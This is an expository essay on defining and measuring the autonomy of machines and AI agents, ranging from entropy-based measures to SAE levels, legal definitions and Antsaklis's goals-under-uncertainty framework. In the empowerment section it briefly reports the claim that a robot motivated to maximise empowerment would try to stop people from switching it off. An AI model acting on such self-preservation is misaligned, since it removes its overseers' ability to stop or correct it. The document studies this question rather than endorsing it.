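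The extra bit suggests that the measure partly detects memory, and Bertschinger (2009) also reported a close relationship between the two. In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues trained agents to reproduce a repeating pattern and varied how often the agents could see it. A₀ made up most of the information that predicted an agent's next state when the pattern was usually hidden, but little of it when the pattern was usually visible. This makes sense because memory is useful when an agent can't see what it needs. The score therefore depends on how much information the task hides, as well as on the agent.

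Albantakis also points out that the networks learned what the signals meant from their environment, so a long enough record of past signals might explain the extra bit and reduce the score to zero. With a very long record, the measure might pick up only random noise inside the system. Albantakis argues that memory shouldn't be discounted altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

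### Deciding what controls what

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend Aₘ when the system can't influence its environment. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment and using

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

For example, suppose a heater on a timer alternates between on and off each minute, and a small box around it is always hot when the heater is on and cold when it is off. The heater's state can be determined from the box's temperature, so A₀ is 0, even though the timer controls everything. A* is 1 bit, as expected.

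But A* can include regularity that comes from the environment rather than the system. If the weather stays the same from one minute to the next 90% of the time, the working frost heater usually stays the same too, and its A* is 0.531 bits. The faulty heater has the same A*. An analyst therefore has to know what controls what before choosing a formula, but finding that out was much of the reason for measuring.

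When the system and the environment influence each other, records of what happened may not show which one caused it. Bertschinger and colleagues propose a causal version of their measure for cases where the analyst knows how the parts interact. It is based on what would happen if someone set the system's state directly, for example by switching the heater on by hand in mild weather. Albantakis calculated a causal version for the evolved networks and found that it varied considerably among networks that had solved the same task. It therefore depends on how a network is built, and two systems that behave identically can differ in autonomy.

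The measures give conflicting results for the push-button lamp, even though nobody disputes how it works. The lamp's next state depends on its present state and the button together, and neither alone helps predict it. Its A₀ is 1 bit, the maximum, although a person pressing the button can control it completely. Its A* is 0. Its G-autonomy is also 0, because a linear forecast can't represent a switch that reverses the lamp's state. Ingel and colleagues suggest separating the information that only the system's state provides from the information that requires both the state and the outside input. They think the first part may be a better measure of autonomy, and for the lamp it would be zero. However, there are several competing methods for separating the two.

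### Moving the boundary and changing the variables

The scores also depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Krakauer and colleagues prove that moving part of the environment into the system can never lower Aₘ or A*, and may raise them. Counting the outside air as part of the working heater changes nothing physical, but it raises A₀ from 0 to 1 bit, because the weather that determines the heater's next state is now inside the system. Krakauer and colleagues use this property to look for natural boundaries, by enlarging a system until its autonomy stops increasing. In this example, their procedure would make the weather part of the heater.

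Adding a duplicate can have the opposite effect. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, consider a variable that is G-autonomous until the analyst adds an exact copy of it to the outside variables. The copy predicts the original as well as the original's own past does, so the original is no longer autonomous, although the two together still are. A car with a backup speedometer could lose its autonomy in this way if the analyst counted the backup as part of the environment.

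Even with a fixed boundary, the choice of variables and time scale affects whether a system appears autonomous. Bown and Martin describe a driverless car whose passenger tells it to go to a café, a school and the shops. Second by second, while the passenger is on the phone, the car's own past predicts its speed much better than anything the passenger does. Over an afternoon, the passenger's commands predict where the car will be, so it no longer appears autonomous. Both results are correct, since the first concerns how the car drives and the second where it goes. For the tape player, they suggest recording which tape is loaded and whether it is playing, instead of the sound, because these variables show that somebody else makes the decisions.

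The chosen variables can't represent some failures. Bertschinger and colleagues tested their measure on gliders, small patterns that travel across the Game of Life, a simulation in which grid cells switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider's past predicts its movement well in open space. As Bown and Martin note, though, most collisions destroy it, and a record of the glider's states has no entry for a glider that no longer exists. The measure therefore indicates high autonomy where the glider survives but doesn't cover the conditions in which it is destroyed.

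### Empowerment and usefulness

Empowerment measures how much a system's actions could affect what it later senses, which is a different property from self-determination. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, define it for a system in a given state as

Empowerment = max I(next sensor reading; action)

where the maximum is over every way of choosing actions, including ways the system never uses. A robot on a grid might be able to stay still or step in four directions, and sense exactly where it ends up. In open space it has five distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps, which leaves three outcomes and 1.58 bits. A robot that is switched off has none.

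A clock with no sensors has zero empowerment, even if its autonomy score is high. A remote-controlled car could have high empowerment even if a person chooses every turn, because the calculation doesn't depend on who chooses the actions. Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as a motivation for artificial agents, and argue that maintaining it would help them achieve constitutive autonomy, or self-production. They add that a robot with this motivation would try to stop people from switching it off. But empowerment isn't defined in terms of a task, so it doesn't measure whether a robot would use its options well.

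The other measures don't refer to a task either. Suppose an electrician wires the working frost heater backwards, so that it comes on in mild weather and goes off in cold weather, and the pipes freeze. Entropy depends on how likely the states are, not what they mean, so the backwards heater has the same Aₘ and A* as the correct one. Its G-autonomy is also the same. These measures can show whether a system's past helps predict its future, which helps detect memory or outside control. But they can't show whether the heater will keep the pipes from freezing, because that depends on what the heater is for and how cold the winter gets.

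## Autonomy as acting without human intervention

Most engineers and lawyers judge a machine's autonomy by how much a person has to do while it runs, which is simpler than estimating entropies. The University of Queensland's law school defines technological autonomy as the ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. It adds that autonomy is a relation, because a system can only be autonomous from someone or something. This definition covers many machines that already exist, so lawyers can apply it to current problems.

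It is hard to say which of two machines needs less help, because people may choose a machine's actions, approve them, watch for trouble or take over after a failure. The well-known autonomy scales rank these kinds of help in different orders.

### Ten levels of computer control

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. Their ten-level scale of automation became the model for many later ones. Williams (2015), in *Defining Autonomy in Systems*, a chapter in a NATO volume, gives Sheridan's later wording. For a vehicle whose arm has to pick up a lost instrument, the levels are roughly:

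1. The computer gives no help, and the operator does everything.
2. The computer lists every way of gripping the instrument.
3. It cuts the list to a few grips.
4. It recommends one.
5. It uses the recommended grip if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto the grip, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and always reports afterwards.
8. It reports afterwards only if the operator asks.
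9. It reports afterwards only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the operator.

At the first four levels, the operator decides what the arm does, and the computer at most gives advice. If the operator does nothing, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6. This difference matters if the operator is distracted or has lost the connection.

Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. An engineer could raise the system from level 7 to level 8 by switching off a notification, without making the arm more capable. The scale also leaves out how murky the water is and what the arm can pick up. Williams points out that the numbers only rank the levels, so level 6 isn't twice as autonomous as level 3.

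Some later scales change their criterion partway up. Clough's 2002 scale for unmanned aircraft, which Williams reproduces, puts a remotely piloted vehicle at level 0 and one that adapts to its own faults at level 4. From level 5, the aircraft has to coordinate with other aircraft, so a lone aircraft couldn't get past level 4, however little human help it needed.

### Different levels for different parts of a job

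A single number also does not show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, the undersea vehicle might scan the seabed and pick out likely objects by itself, let the operator choose the grip, and then move the arm by itself.

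Proud, Hart and Mrozinski made a similar grid for NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2003. Williams reproduces the grid, which has eight levels for each of four functions: observe, orient, decide and act. In the "decide" column, a computer at level 5 ranks the options and shows a person all the results, with the reasons for them. At level 7 it shows a shorter list without reasons, and at level 8 it shows nothing.

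Eight levels for each of four functions give 8⁴, or 4,096, possible combinations. Some are easy to rank, since a system at level 5 in every function is more automated than one at level 3 in every function. But if one system observes at level 7 and acts at level 2, another does the reverse, and they match in the other two functions, neither ranks higher unless somebody decides how much each function matters. A ranking with such gaps is a partial order.

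Which part of a task is automated can matter more than how much of it is automated. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people do a simulated control task with various divisions of work between person and computer. While the automation worked, people did best when the computer carried out the decisions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Reducing human intervention in normal use can therefore make it harder for people to intervene after a failure.

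### The SAE levels for cars

SAE International's J3016 standard has six levels of driving automation, which depend on who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system can't continue | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
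| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Driver, when the system requests it | Stated conditions |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Stated conditions |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. If the car also steers itself along its lane while the driver supervises, it is Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over on request. At Level 4, the system has to bring the car to a safe state by itself.

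The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. The level doesn't depend on how wide this domain is. A shuttle that only circles one car park at walking pace in dry weather can be Level 4, while a system that steers along most of a country's motorways while the driver supervises is Level 2. The shuttle ranks higher because nobody has to supervise it, even though it works in far fewer conditions.

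Between Levels 4 and 5, the criterion changes from human involvement to where the car can drive. A passenger has nothing to do at either level while the system is driving, but Level 5 requires the car to work in far more places.

J3016 also assigns levels by what the makers intend. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 system even during trials in which a test driver sits ready at the wheel. A company can sell a very capable car as Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it.

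### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers intended it to work without the user's involvement. The paper uses "AI agent" to mean software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. It describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

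They illustrate the levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. As an *operator*, she plans the work herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. As a *collaborator*, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a *consultant*, she comments on the agent's plan and can pause it, but can't take control.

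When the user is an *approver*, the agent contacts her only if it needs something such as a password or permission for a consequential step. For a report, it chooses the format itself and asks her to confirm it, whereas an agent whose user is a *consultant* might ask what kind of report she wants. As an *observer*, she can only read the agent's activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

The agent could be equally good at research at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but does thousands of sums in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

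The user can be another AI agent, so the scale does not exactly measure human involvement. An agent that constantly consults a second program has low autonomy even if no person is involved.

Their proposed test fits the definition less well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. Suppose a developer builds an agent to ask for advice at each stage but to carry on if nobody answers. If it succeeds without answers, it counts as Level 5, even though the developer designed it for a user who acts as a consultant. The test measures the least help the agent needs, which is closer to a capability than to a design decision.

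Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five roles for public offices and other regulated settings, where they argue that designers can't set autonomy and agency independently. People have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so it should have less power to do damage. They would let an agent scan new legislation and post briefings with almost no supervision, because it can't alter official records, but they would have an official trigger each step taken by an agent that can.

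This is advice about which combinations are wise, so it doesn't refute Feng and colleagues' claim that the two properties are distinct. Safin and Balta only sketch curves of equally acceptable combinations and don't propose a formula.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

Self-sufficiency and self-directedness, the two senses of autonomy that Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished in 2013, can combine to cause trouble in four ways:

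| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine do more than it can handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: people don't let the machine do what it can |

NASA's closely managed Mars rovers were a case of under-reliance. A machine in the top right corner, both able and free to act, can still work poorly with people, even though that position looks ideal. David Woods, who co-wrote the paper, calls such machines "strong silent automation" when they don't show people what they are doing or will do next.

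Self-sufficiency corresponds to capable autonomy, and self-directedness mostly to granted autonomy. The autonomy a system exercises in use can also differ from the autonomy people grant it. If a driver falls asleep in a Level 2 car, the car drives unsupervised for a few minutes, although the driver has given it no additional permission. Its exercised autonomy then exceeds its granted autonomy, and possibly its capable autonomy too. A single scale of human involvement cannot represent this case, because the car is Level 2 by design but the driver does as little as a Level 4 passenger.

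### The washing machine

Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design* that independence alone can't separate autonomy from automation. They compare a washing machine, a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. All three are quite independent of people while they work, but most people would call the washing machine automatic. If autonomy only meant working without human intervention, the washing machine would be fully autonomous during every cycle, because it fills, heats, turns, drains and spins without help.

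Many technical systems act without human intervention. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation's *Autonomous systems* mentions fire alarms and airbags, which have worked without human control for a long time. Airbags have to work this way because a driver couldn't trigger one in time.

Under the intervention-only definition, a washing machine is autonomous unless sorting the clothes, loading the drum and choosing a programme count as intervention. Counting them would mean that a driverless taxi isn't autonomous either, since a passenger gets in and chooses the destination before it starts.

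One could also accept the conclusion and call the washing machine autonomous. *Autonomous systems*, an article by the roboticist David Lane in the engineering magazine Ingenia, includes modern upmarket washing machines because their increasingly complex cycles let them "decide" some things for themselves. But suppose an old machine runs every wash for exactly 60 minutes, while a new one weighs the load, checks how dirty the water is and adjusts the cycle. Neither needs help during a wash, so both meet the intervention-only definition equally well, even though the new machine copes with a much wider range of laundry.

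The definition also does not require the system to succeed. Goodrich and colleagues describe automation as fixed patterns of action that a machine executes whether or not they achieve the desired effect. The old washing machine will run for its 60 minutes without human intervention even if there is no detergent in the drawer. Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge that designers could make almost any system highly autonomous by removing its contact with people and giving it free choice, but that most such systems would then perform badly. They therefore assume satisfactory performance from the start.

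Their own solution is to combine independence with the complexity of the task, which they define roughly as the number of ways to carry it out. They add that people's idea of a complex task changes, so the first washing machines were more autonomous in their day than the same machines would be now. This describes how people use the word "autonomous", but it is awkward for a measure of autonomy to change when the machine and its task have not.

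### Definitions in standards and law

Standards bodies and governments rely heavily on the absence of human intervention to define autonomy, but they combine it with different criteria. ISO 8373, the international vocabulary for robotics, defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The reference to sensing probably excludes the old washing machine, at least if a timer controls the whole cycle. The new one would meet the definition. Under the 2012 edition, which Williams quotes, every robot has "a degree of autonomy".

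ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for artificial intelligence, has a much stricter definition. A system is autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. Under this definition, a taxi that can cross a city unaided but can't change its purpose is automated, not autonomous. The Bavarian institute objects that several other definitions explicitly state that people set the goals in advance. It also asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it.

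The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires only a weak form of autonomy. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems that work only with full manual involvement. A program that produces its output by itself is independent enough, even if a person types in the inputs.

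An ordinary washing machine would probably pass that test too. It still isn't an AI system under the Act, because an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The Act therefore relies mainly on inference, and little on autonomy, to separate AI from ordinary automation.

EU law uses the word differently for machinery. The 2023 Machinery Regulation calls mobile machinery autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The Bavarian institute points out that, under this definition, a machine would stop being autonomous if one of those functions failed, although it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe.

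The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, but one that can only engage targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Negotiators under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons used similar wording in a May 2025 draft, which covers weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks".

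A landmine, like a washing machine, needs no human intervention once someone has set it up. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes its control system as a simple rule that detonates the mine if the weight on it falls within a certain range. In a crude sense, the mine also selects its target. Defining autonomy only as acting without human intervention would therefore make landmines autonomous weapons. The American directive avoids this problem by excluding mines by name.

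NATO's 2020 definition, quoted in Tsagas's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), covers autonomous systems in general. Under it, such systems decide and act to reach desired goals "based on acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness", and their course of action may be unpredictable. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found that official definitions of autonomous weapons emphasise different aspects, which leads to different treatments of the ethical and legal problems. They define an autonomous weapon as one that can change its internal states to reach given goals in a changing environment, and can identify, select and attack targets, all without another agent's intervention. A weapon that people keep under some form of control can still meet this definition, because it concerns what the weapon can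 do.

| Text | Goals | Uncertainty | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 8373 | Intended tasks | Indirectly, through sensing | None by people |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system can change its goal or domain of use | Not mentioned | None, and no outside control or oversight |
| EU AI Act | Explicit or implicit objectives | Not required, though the system may adapt | Some independence is enough |
| Directive 3000.09 | Selecting and engaging targets | Not in the definition | None by an operator after activation |
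| UN draft of May 2025 | Identifying or selecting targets, and engaging them | Not in the definition | None by a user during those tasks |
| NATO (2020) | Desired goals | Changing awareness of the situation | Not in the quoted wording |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Given goals | A changing environment | None by another agent |

None of these texts states how much uncertainty a system must handle to count as autonomous. Under the directive, a weapon that recognises one type of radar in an empty desert and a weapon that distinguishes soldiers from civilians in a crowded city could both qualify.

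Tsagas criticizes Taddeo and Blanchard's definition for a different reason: it covers only weapons deployed to exert physical force. This leaves out targeting software such as Lavender, which Israel has used to choose targets for other weapons, according to press reports. His proposed definition includes such software, though he admits that critics may find it too broad for practical regulation.

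Some governments prefer not to define autonomy. A House of Lords committee criticised the British government in 2023 for having no definition, but the government still declined to adopt one. According to Tsagas, the government reasoned that definitions often lead to legal restrictions, which could harm national defence. Without a definition, it is harder for others to know which weapons a British policy on autonomy would cover.

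### The argument over levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon replace levels of autonomy with a different framework. The board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and found them unhelpful for design. It objected that the studies focus on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together, and that they wrongly suggest a vehicle can operate at one fixed level for an entire mission.

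A drone's flight shows why this is a mistake. The drone might take off by itself, follow a route that a person has drawn, and circle while an analyst studies the video. If it loses contact, it might return to base by itself. The division of work between people and the drone changes from one phase to the next, and the drone can do several of these jobs at once. The board's own definition, quoted in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), applies autonomy to "a particular action of a system", so it doesn't need a single level for the drone.

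Under the board's replacement, designers work out who or what makes each decision at each level of command, how this changes over the mission, and the trade-offs of each arrangement. The board thought the armed forces made too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic landing and return to base.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels lead designers to think a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. In practice, people get new tasks, such as monitoring the machine and working out what it is doing. They also argue that the levels don't always have a clear order, since the same function can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness.

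Levels of automation have also not reliably predicted how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of these levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems of real operating environments instead of artificially constrained tasks. Their doubts about the models weaken the case for choosing a level from a chart and expecting operators to behave as planned.

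Many writers now classify functions instead of whole machines. SIPRI sorts the functions of weapon systems into movement, self-maintenance, cooperation, intelligence gathering and the use of force, and reports growing agreement that the last two cause the most concern. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, for example, can detect intruders but reportedly needs a person's authorisation to fire at them. Williams recommends "system with autonomous functions" over "autonomous system". Williams's term is more exact, but it still requires a definition of what makes a function autonomous.

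Williams also gives the best reason to keep levels, which is that they help people who aren't designing systems. Simple scales give policymakers a reasonable understanding of how people and machines share control, and are easy to put into laws and regulations. He admits they are too ambiguous for engineering. Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses levels for communication, building on the six SAE levels to describe how people and machines work together in a technology.

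The SAE levels are useful to lawmakers because they correspond to duties. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, a Level 3 driver has to respond to a request to take over, and a Level 4 passenger can sleep. Legislators can write these duties into a statute, and a court can decide whether the driver fulfilled them. The Defense Science Board's criticisms mostly concern the design of military systems, so they don't count strongly against this use. But a buyer who wants to know whether a Level 4 car can drive in snow has to check its operational design domain, because the level doesn't specify this.

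## Autonomy as achieving goals under uncertainty

Unlike the SAE levels, Antsaklis's definition of autonomy includes the conditions a system has to cope with. In Definition 1 of his 2020 paper, a system S is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U if S can achieve every goal in G, in the presence of all the uncertainties in U, "by itself, without external intervention".

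Anyone who calls a system autonomous in this sense has to state its goals and the uncertainties it can handle. The same car can be autonomous for one set of goals and uncertainties and not for another. Antsaklis adds that a car that isn't autonomous as a whole can have autonomous functions, such as anti-lock brakes and lane-keeping, each with its own goals and uncertainties. The Defense Science Board similarly applies the word to particular actions of a system.

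### The parts of the definition

A system has to achieve all the goals in G, presumably together, but goals can conflict. A car can't both hold 65 miles per hour and keep a safe distance from a car ahead that is doing 50, so the designer has to rewrite the first goal as "hold 65 unless the car ahead is slower".

The system must also cope with all the uncertainties in U, which most naturally means any combination of them. Suppose the simplified car from the textbook on feedback, whose speed is 10(u − 0.5w) on a climb of w percent, has a throttle angle u of at most 9 degrees. At full throttle, it does 10(9 − 0.5 × 5) = 65 on a 5% climb, so it can't hold 65 on anything steeper. Now suppose a headwind slows the car as much as an extra 2% of climb. The car can hold 65 on a 4% climb in still air, or on a level road against the wind, but on a 4% climb against the wind it slows to 10(9 − 0.5 × 6)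 = 60. If U includes both the climb and the wind, the car isn't autonomous under U with respect to holding 65.

U contains only uncertainties that are relevant to the goals, so changing the goals can change U. For example, a traffic jam matters if a car has to arrive by nine o'clock, but not if it can arrive at any time. Antsaklis gives a more technical example, in which some unknowns affect whether a system stays stable and others affect whether it can follow a target.

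"External intervention" covers help from other machines as well as from people. The system must also be able to repeat its performance over long periods, so a car that crosses a city once by luck doesn't qualify.

Antsaklis allows goals with probabilities attached, such as keeping a system stable with 95% probability. Otherwise, hardly any real vehicle would qualify as autonomous, because none arrives safely every time. But the probability of success can depend on how often each uncertainty occurs, which a list of uncertainties doesn't show. Suppose a car arrives on time on 99% of dry days and 80% of snowy days. If it snows one day in ten, the car is on time on about 97% of days and meets a 95% target, but if it snows four days in ten, the car is on time on only about 91% of days and misses it. The analyst has to either state how often it snows or require 95% in each kind of weather.

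### From spacecraft control to a general definition

Antsaklis traces the definition to a summer he spent at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working out what a spacecraft would need to act alone, which he describes as bringing Houston Control on board. Antsaklis, Passino and Wang (1988), in *Autonomous Control Systems*, discuss planned vehicles that would manoeuvre at hypersonic speeds high in the atmosphere. Engineers can't know the air's density there precisely, and the resulting errors could push a vehicle far enough off course to destroy it. The pilot or ground crew might not have the time or radio contact to step in.

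The 1988 paper requires an autonomous controller to perform well under significant uncertainties for extended periods, and to compensate for failures without outside intervention. It also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. An ordinary fixed controller has a low degree of autonomy because it tolerates only a restricted range of disturbances, while a fully autonomous one "should perhaps" be able to repair its own hardware.

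Most of Definition 1 is already there, but Antsaklis took about thirty years to reach the final wording. In 2011, he defined autonomy by a set of goals and the outside interventions involved, and mentioned disturbances only in his example. *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) defined it as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. Antsaklis's technical report *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels* (2019) contains the version with S, G and U almost word for word.

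### Why the method doesn't count

Definition 1 doesn't mention sensors, feedback or learning. Antsaklis left them out on purpose because "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it". Engineers should therefore judge a system's autonomy by what it can achieve, even if they call it intelligent because of how it works. They can then apply the same test to a car that relies on cameras and one that relies on laser scanners, without having to define intelligence. A task force of control engineers tried to define "intelligent control" in 1993 but found no consensus on what intelligence is, according to its report, which Antsaklis and Rahnama reprint in part.

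Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal". Calling a bridge design optimal means little without a criterion, such as lowest cost, and constraints, such as the load it must carry. In Definition 1, the goals correspond to the criterion and the uncertainties to the constraints. Just as constraints can be too strict for any design to satisfy, uncertainties can be too large for any controller to achieve the goals. For example, no software can stop a fast car within ten metres on sheet ice.

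Antsaklis also holds that every autonomous system is a control system, with some mechanism for making decisions, typically from sensor measurements. Definition 1 doesn't guarantee this. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a gentle nudge from any direction. If the goal is to be at the bottom and the nudges are the uncertainty, the marble meets the definition without deciding anything. Antsaklis could exclude it by requiring a control mechanism, but then how a system achieves its goal would matter after all. It seems more consistent to accept the marble as trivially autonomous. He already applies the definition beyond engineering, for instance to a bacterium that can reach a light but needs help to get past an unexpected obstacle, and to a team that does its work despite absences and broken equipment.

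### The airport train and the city car

Many airports have driverless trains that carry passengers between terminals. The goal is to move people safely from station to station on schedule. The trains run on rails, and the airport can be reasonably sure that nobody will cross them. The main remaining uncertainty is how passengers will get on and off.

A car driving itself across a city has a similar goal, but Antsaklis points out that its task is much harder even if it never leaves its lane. It has to deal with traffic lights, drivers who cut in without warning, and pedestrians who step into the road. Bad weather affects its sensors and its braking distance.

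Neither the car nor the train needs a driver, so a definition based only on human intervention would treat them alike. Under Definition 1, they differ because the car's U is much larger. The train succeeds in large part because the builders of the track removed uncertainties that it would otherwise have to handle. A train that could detect a suitcase on the rails and stop would be autonomous under a larger U than one that couldn't.

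The definition doesn't strictly rank the car above the train, though. The car can't carry a hundred passengers along a railway, so the train achieves a goal that the car doesn't. Antsaklis says only that the car is much harder to design.

### Ranking systems without numbers

Antsaklis later combines goals and uncertainties into a single number, but some comparisons don't need one. He ranks one system above another if it achieves the same goals under a larger set of uncertainties, or more goals under the same uncertainties. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) makes a similar point about goals in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*: a car that can overtake and handle intersections can have broader autonomy than one that can only keep its lane, provided it is reliable.

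Both rules follow from a more general one, which is a reconstruction and not something Antsaklis writes out. For each system S, list every pair of goals and uncertainties that it can manage:

A(S) = { (G, U) : S is autonomous with respect to G under U }

S is then at least as autonomous as another system T if A(S) contains everything in A(T).

For example, four imaginary delivery robots share one goal, to bring a parcel to the right door. The possible uncertainties are pedestrians, blocked pavements and snow. The basic robot can avoid pedestrians. The detour robot can also get round a blocked pavement, and the winter robot can avoid pedestrians and drive in snow. The combined robot has all these abilities, but its battery runs out if it has to take a detour in snow.

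| Uncertainties present | Basic | Detour | Winter | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrians | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked pavements | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Snow | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrians and blocked pavements | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pedestrians and snow | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked pavements and snow | No | No | No | No |
| All three | No | No | No | No |

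The detour robot ranks above the basic one because it delivers the parcel in every case where the basic robot does and in two more. The detour and winter robots each succeed in four cases, but each succeeds in two where the other fails, so neither ranks above the other and they aren't equally autonomous. A town with constant roadworks would prefer the detour robot and a ski resort the winter robot, and Definition 1 gives no basis for choosing between them. The ranking is therefore only a partial order.

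The combined robot ranks above all the others, even though it can't handle snow and blocked pavements together. A list of the individual uncertainties it can handle would not show this weakness, so the reconstruction lists sets of uncertainties instead.

The ranking depends on which goals and uncertainties the analyst includes. If playing music counts as a goal and only the basic robot has a loudspeaker, that robot no longer ranks below the detour robot. People comparing systems therefore have to agree first on which goals matter.

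Goodrich and colleagues published a ranking of the same kind in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. They rank one robot above another if it can follow every successful path the other can, plus at least one more. They tested three sets of movement rules on a simulated robot that had to cross a 17-by-17 grid within 50 steps. The robot moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time. They ran 50 trials of each set of rules, using the same random numbers for all three in each trial.

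The first set of rules reached the goal in every trial where the second did and in some others, so it ranked higher. The third reached the goal only twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where the first failed, so the first didn't rank above the third despite succeeding far more often. Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counter-intuitive. Under a strict ranking by containment, one lucky success can prevent a comparison. Antsaklis's probabilistic goals can avoid this problem. If the goal is to cross the grid in at least a tenth of trials, two lucky crossings out of 50 don't achieve it.

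### Is a thermostat autonomous?

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization*, calls it automated but not autonomous. He defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to variations in its environment. This sounds close to Antsaklis's definition, but Sifakis adds that an autonomous agent uses at least one of five functions. In a driverless car, they might work as follows:

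- *Perception*: recognising a cyclist in a camera image.
- *Reflection*: keeping an up-to-date model of the street.
- *Goal management*: choosing whether to overtake the cyclist or stay behind.
- *Planning*: working out a path for overtaking.
- *Self-adaptation*: learning that the brakes are weak and changing how it plans.

According to Sifakis, a thermostat uses none of them. Its designer fixed its goals and the rule for reaching them, and its temperature readings need no interpretation. Sifakis also regards its environment, a room and a heating device, as fully observable and controllable. This last reason is the weakest, because someone may leave a window open, and the thermostat can neither detect this nor close the window. It still keeps the room warm if the heater is powerful enough, because it responds to the falling temperature.

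Antsaklis gives a smart thermostat a higher level of autonomy than a simple one because the smart one uses occupancy sensors and a model of what people find comfortable by day and by night. The simple one can provide comfort with little energy only if the residents change its setting when they go out, come home or go to bed. In terms of G and U, both can hold 20°C despite changes in the weather, but only the smart one can save energy without sacrificing comfort when nobody knows in advance who will be home. If the smart one needed an internet connection to work, however, only the simple one could hold 20°C during an internet outage, and neither would rank above the other.

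Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, gives another reason why thermostats seem less autonomous than cars. A thermostat can translate a request to keep a room at 21°C almost directly into switching a heater on or off, whereas a car asked to go to the airport has to work out the route and every turn of the wheel.

Sifakis and Antsaklis disagree mostly about whether a system's internal workings matter. Suppose an engineer calculates in advance the smart thermostat's response to every possible set of sensor readings and stores the answers in a table. The thermostat behaves exactly as before, so its autonomy is the same under Definition 1. For Sifakis, replacing its planning with a fixed table could make it merely automated. His five functions are useful to engineers building a system, because each poses a different technical problem. Antsaklis's definition is more useful to a buyer,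 who cares whether the thermostat keeps the house warm.

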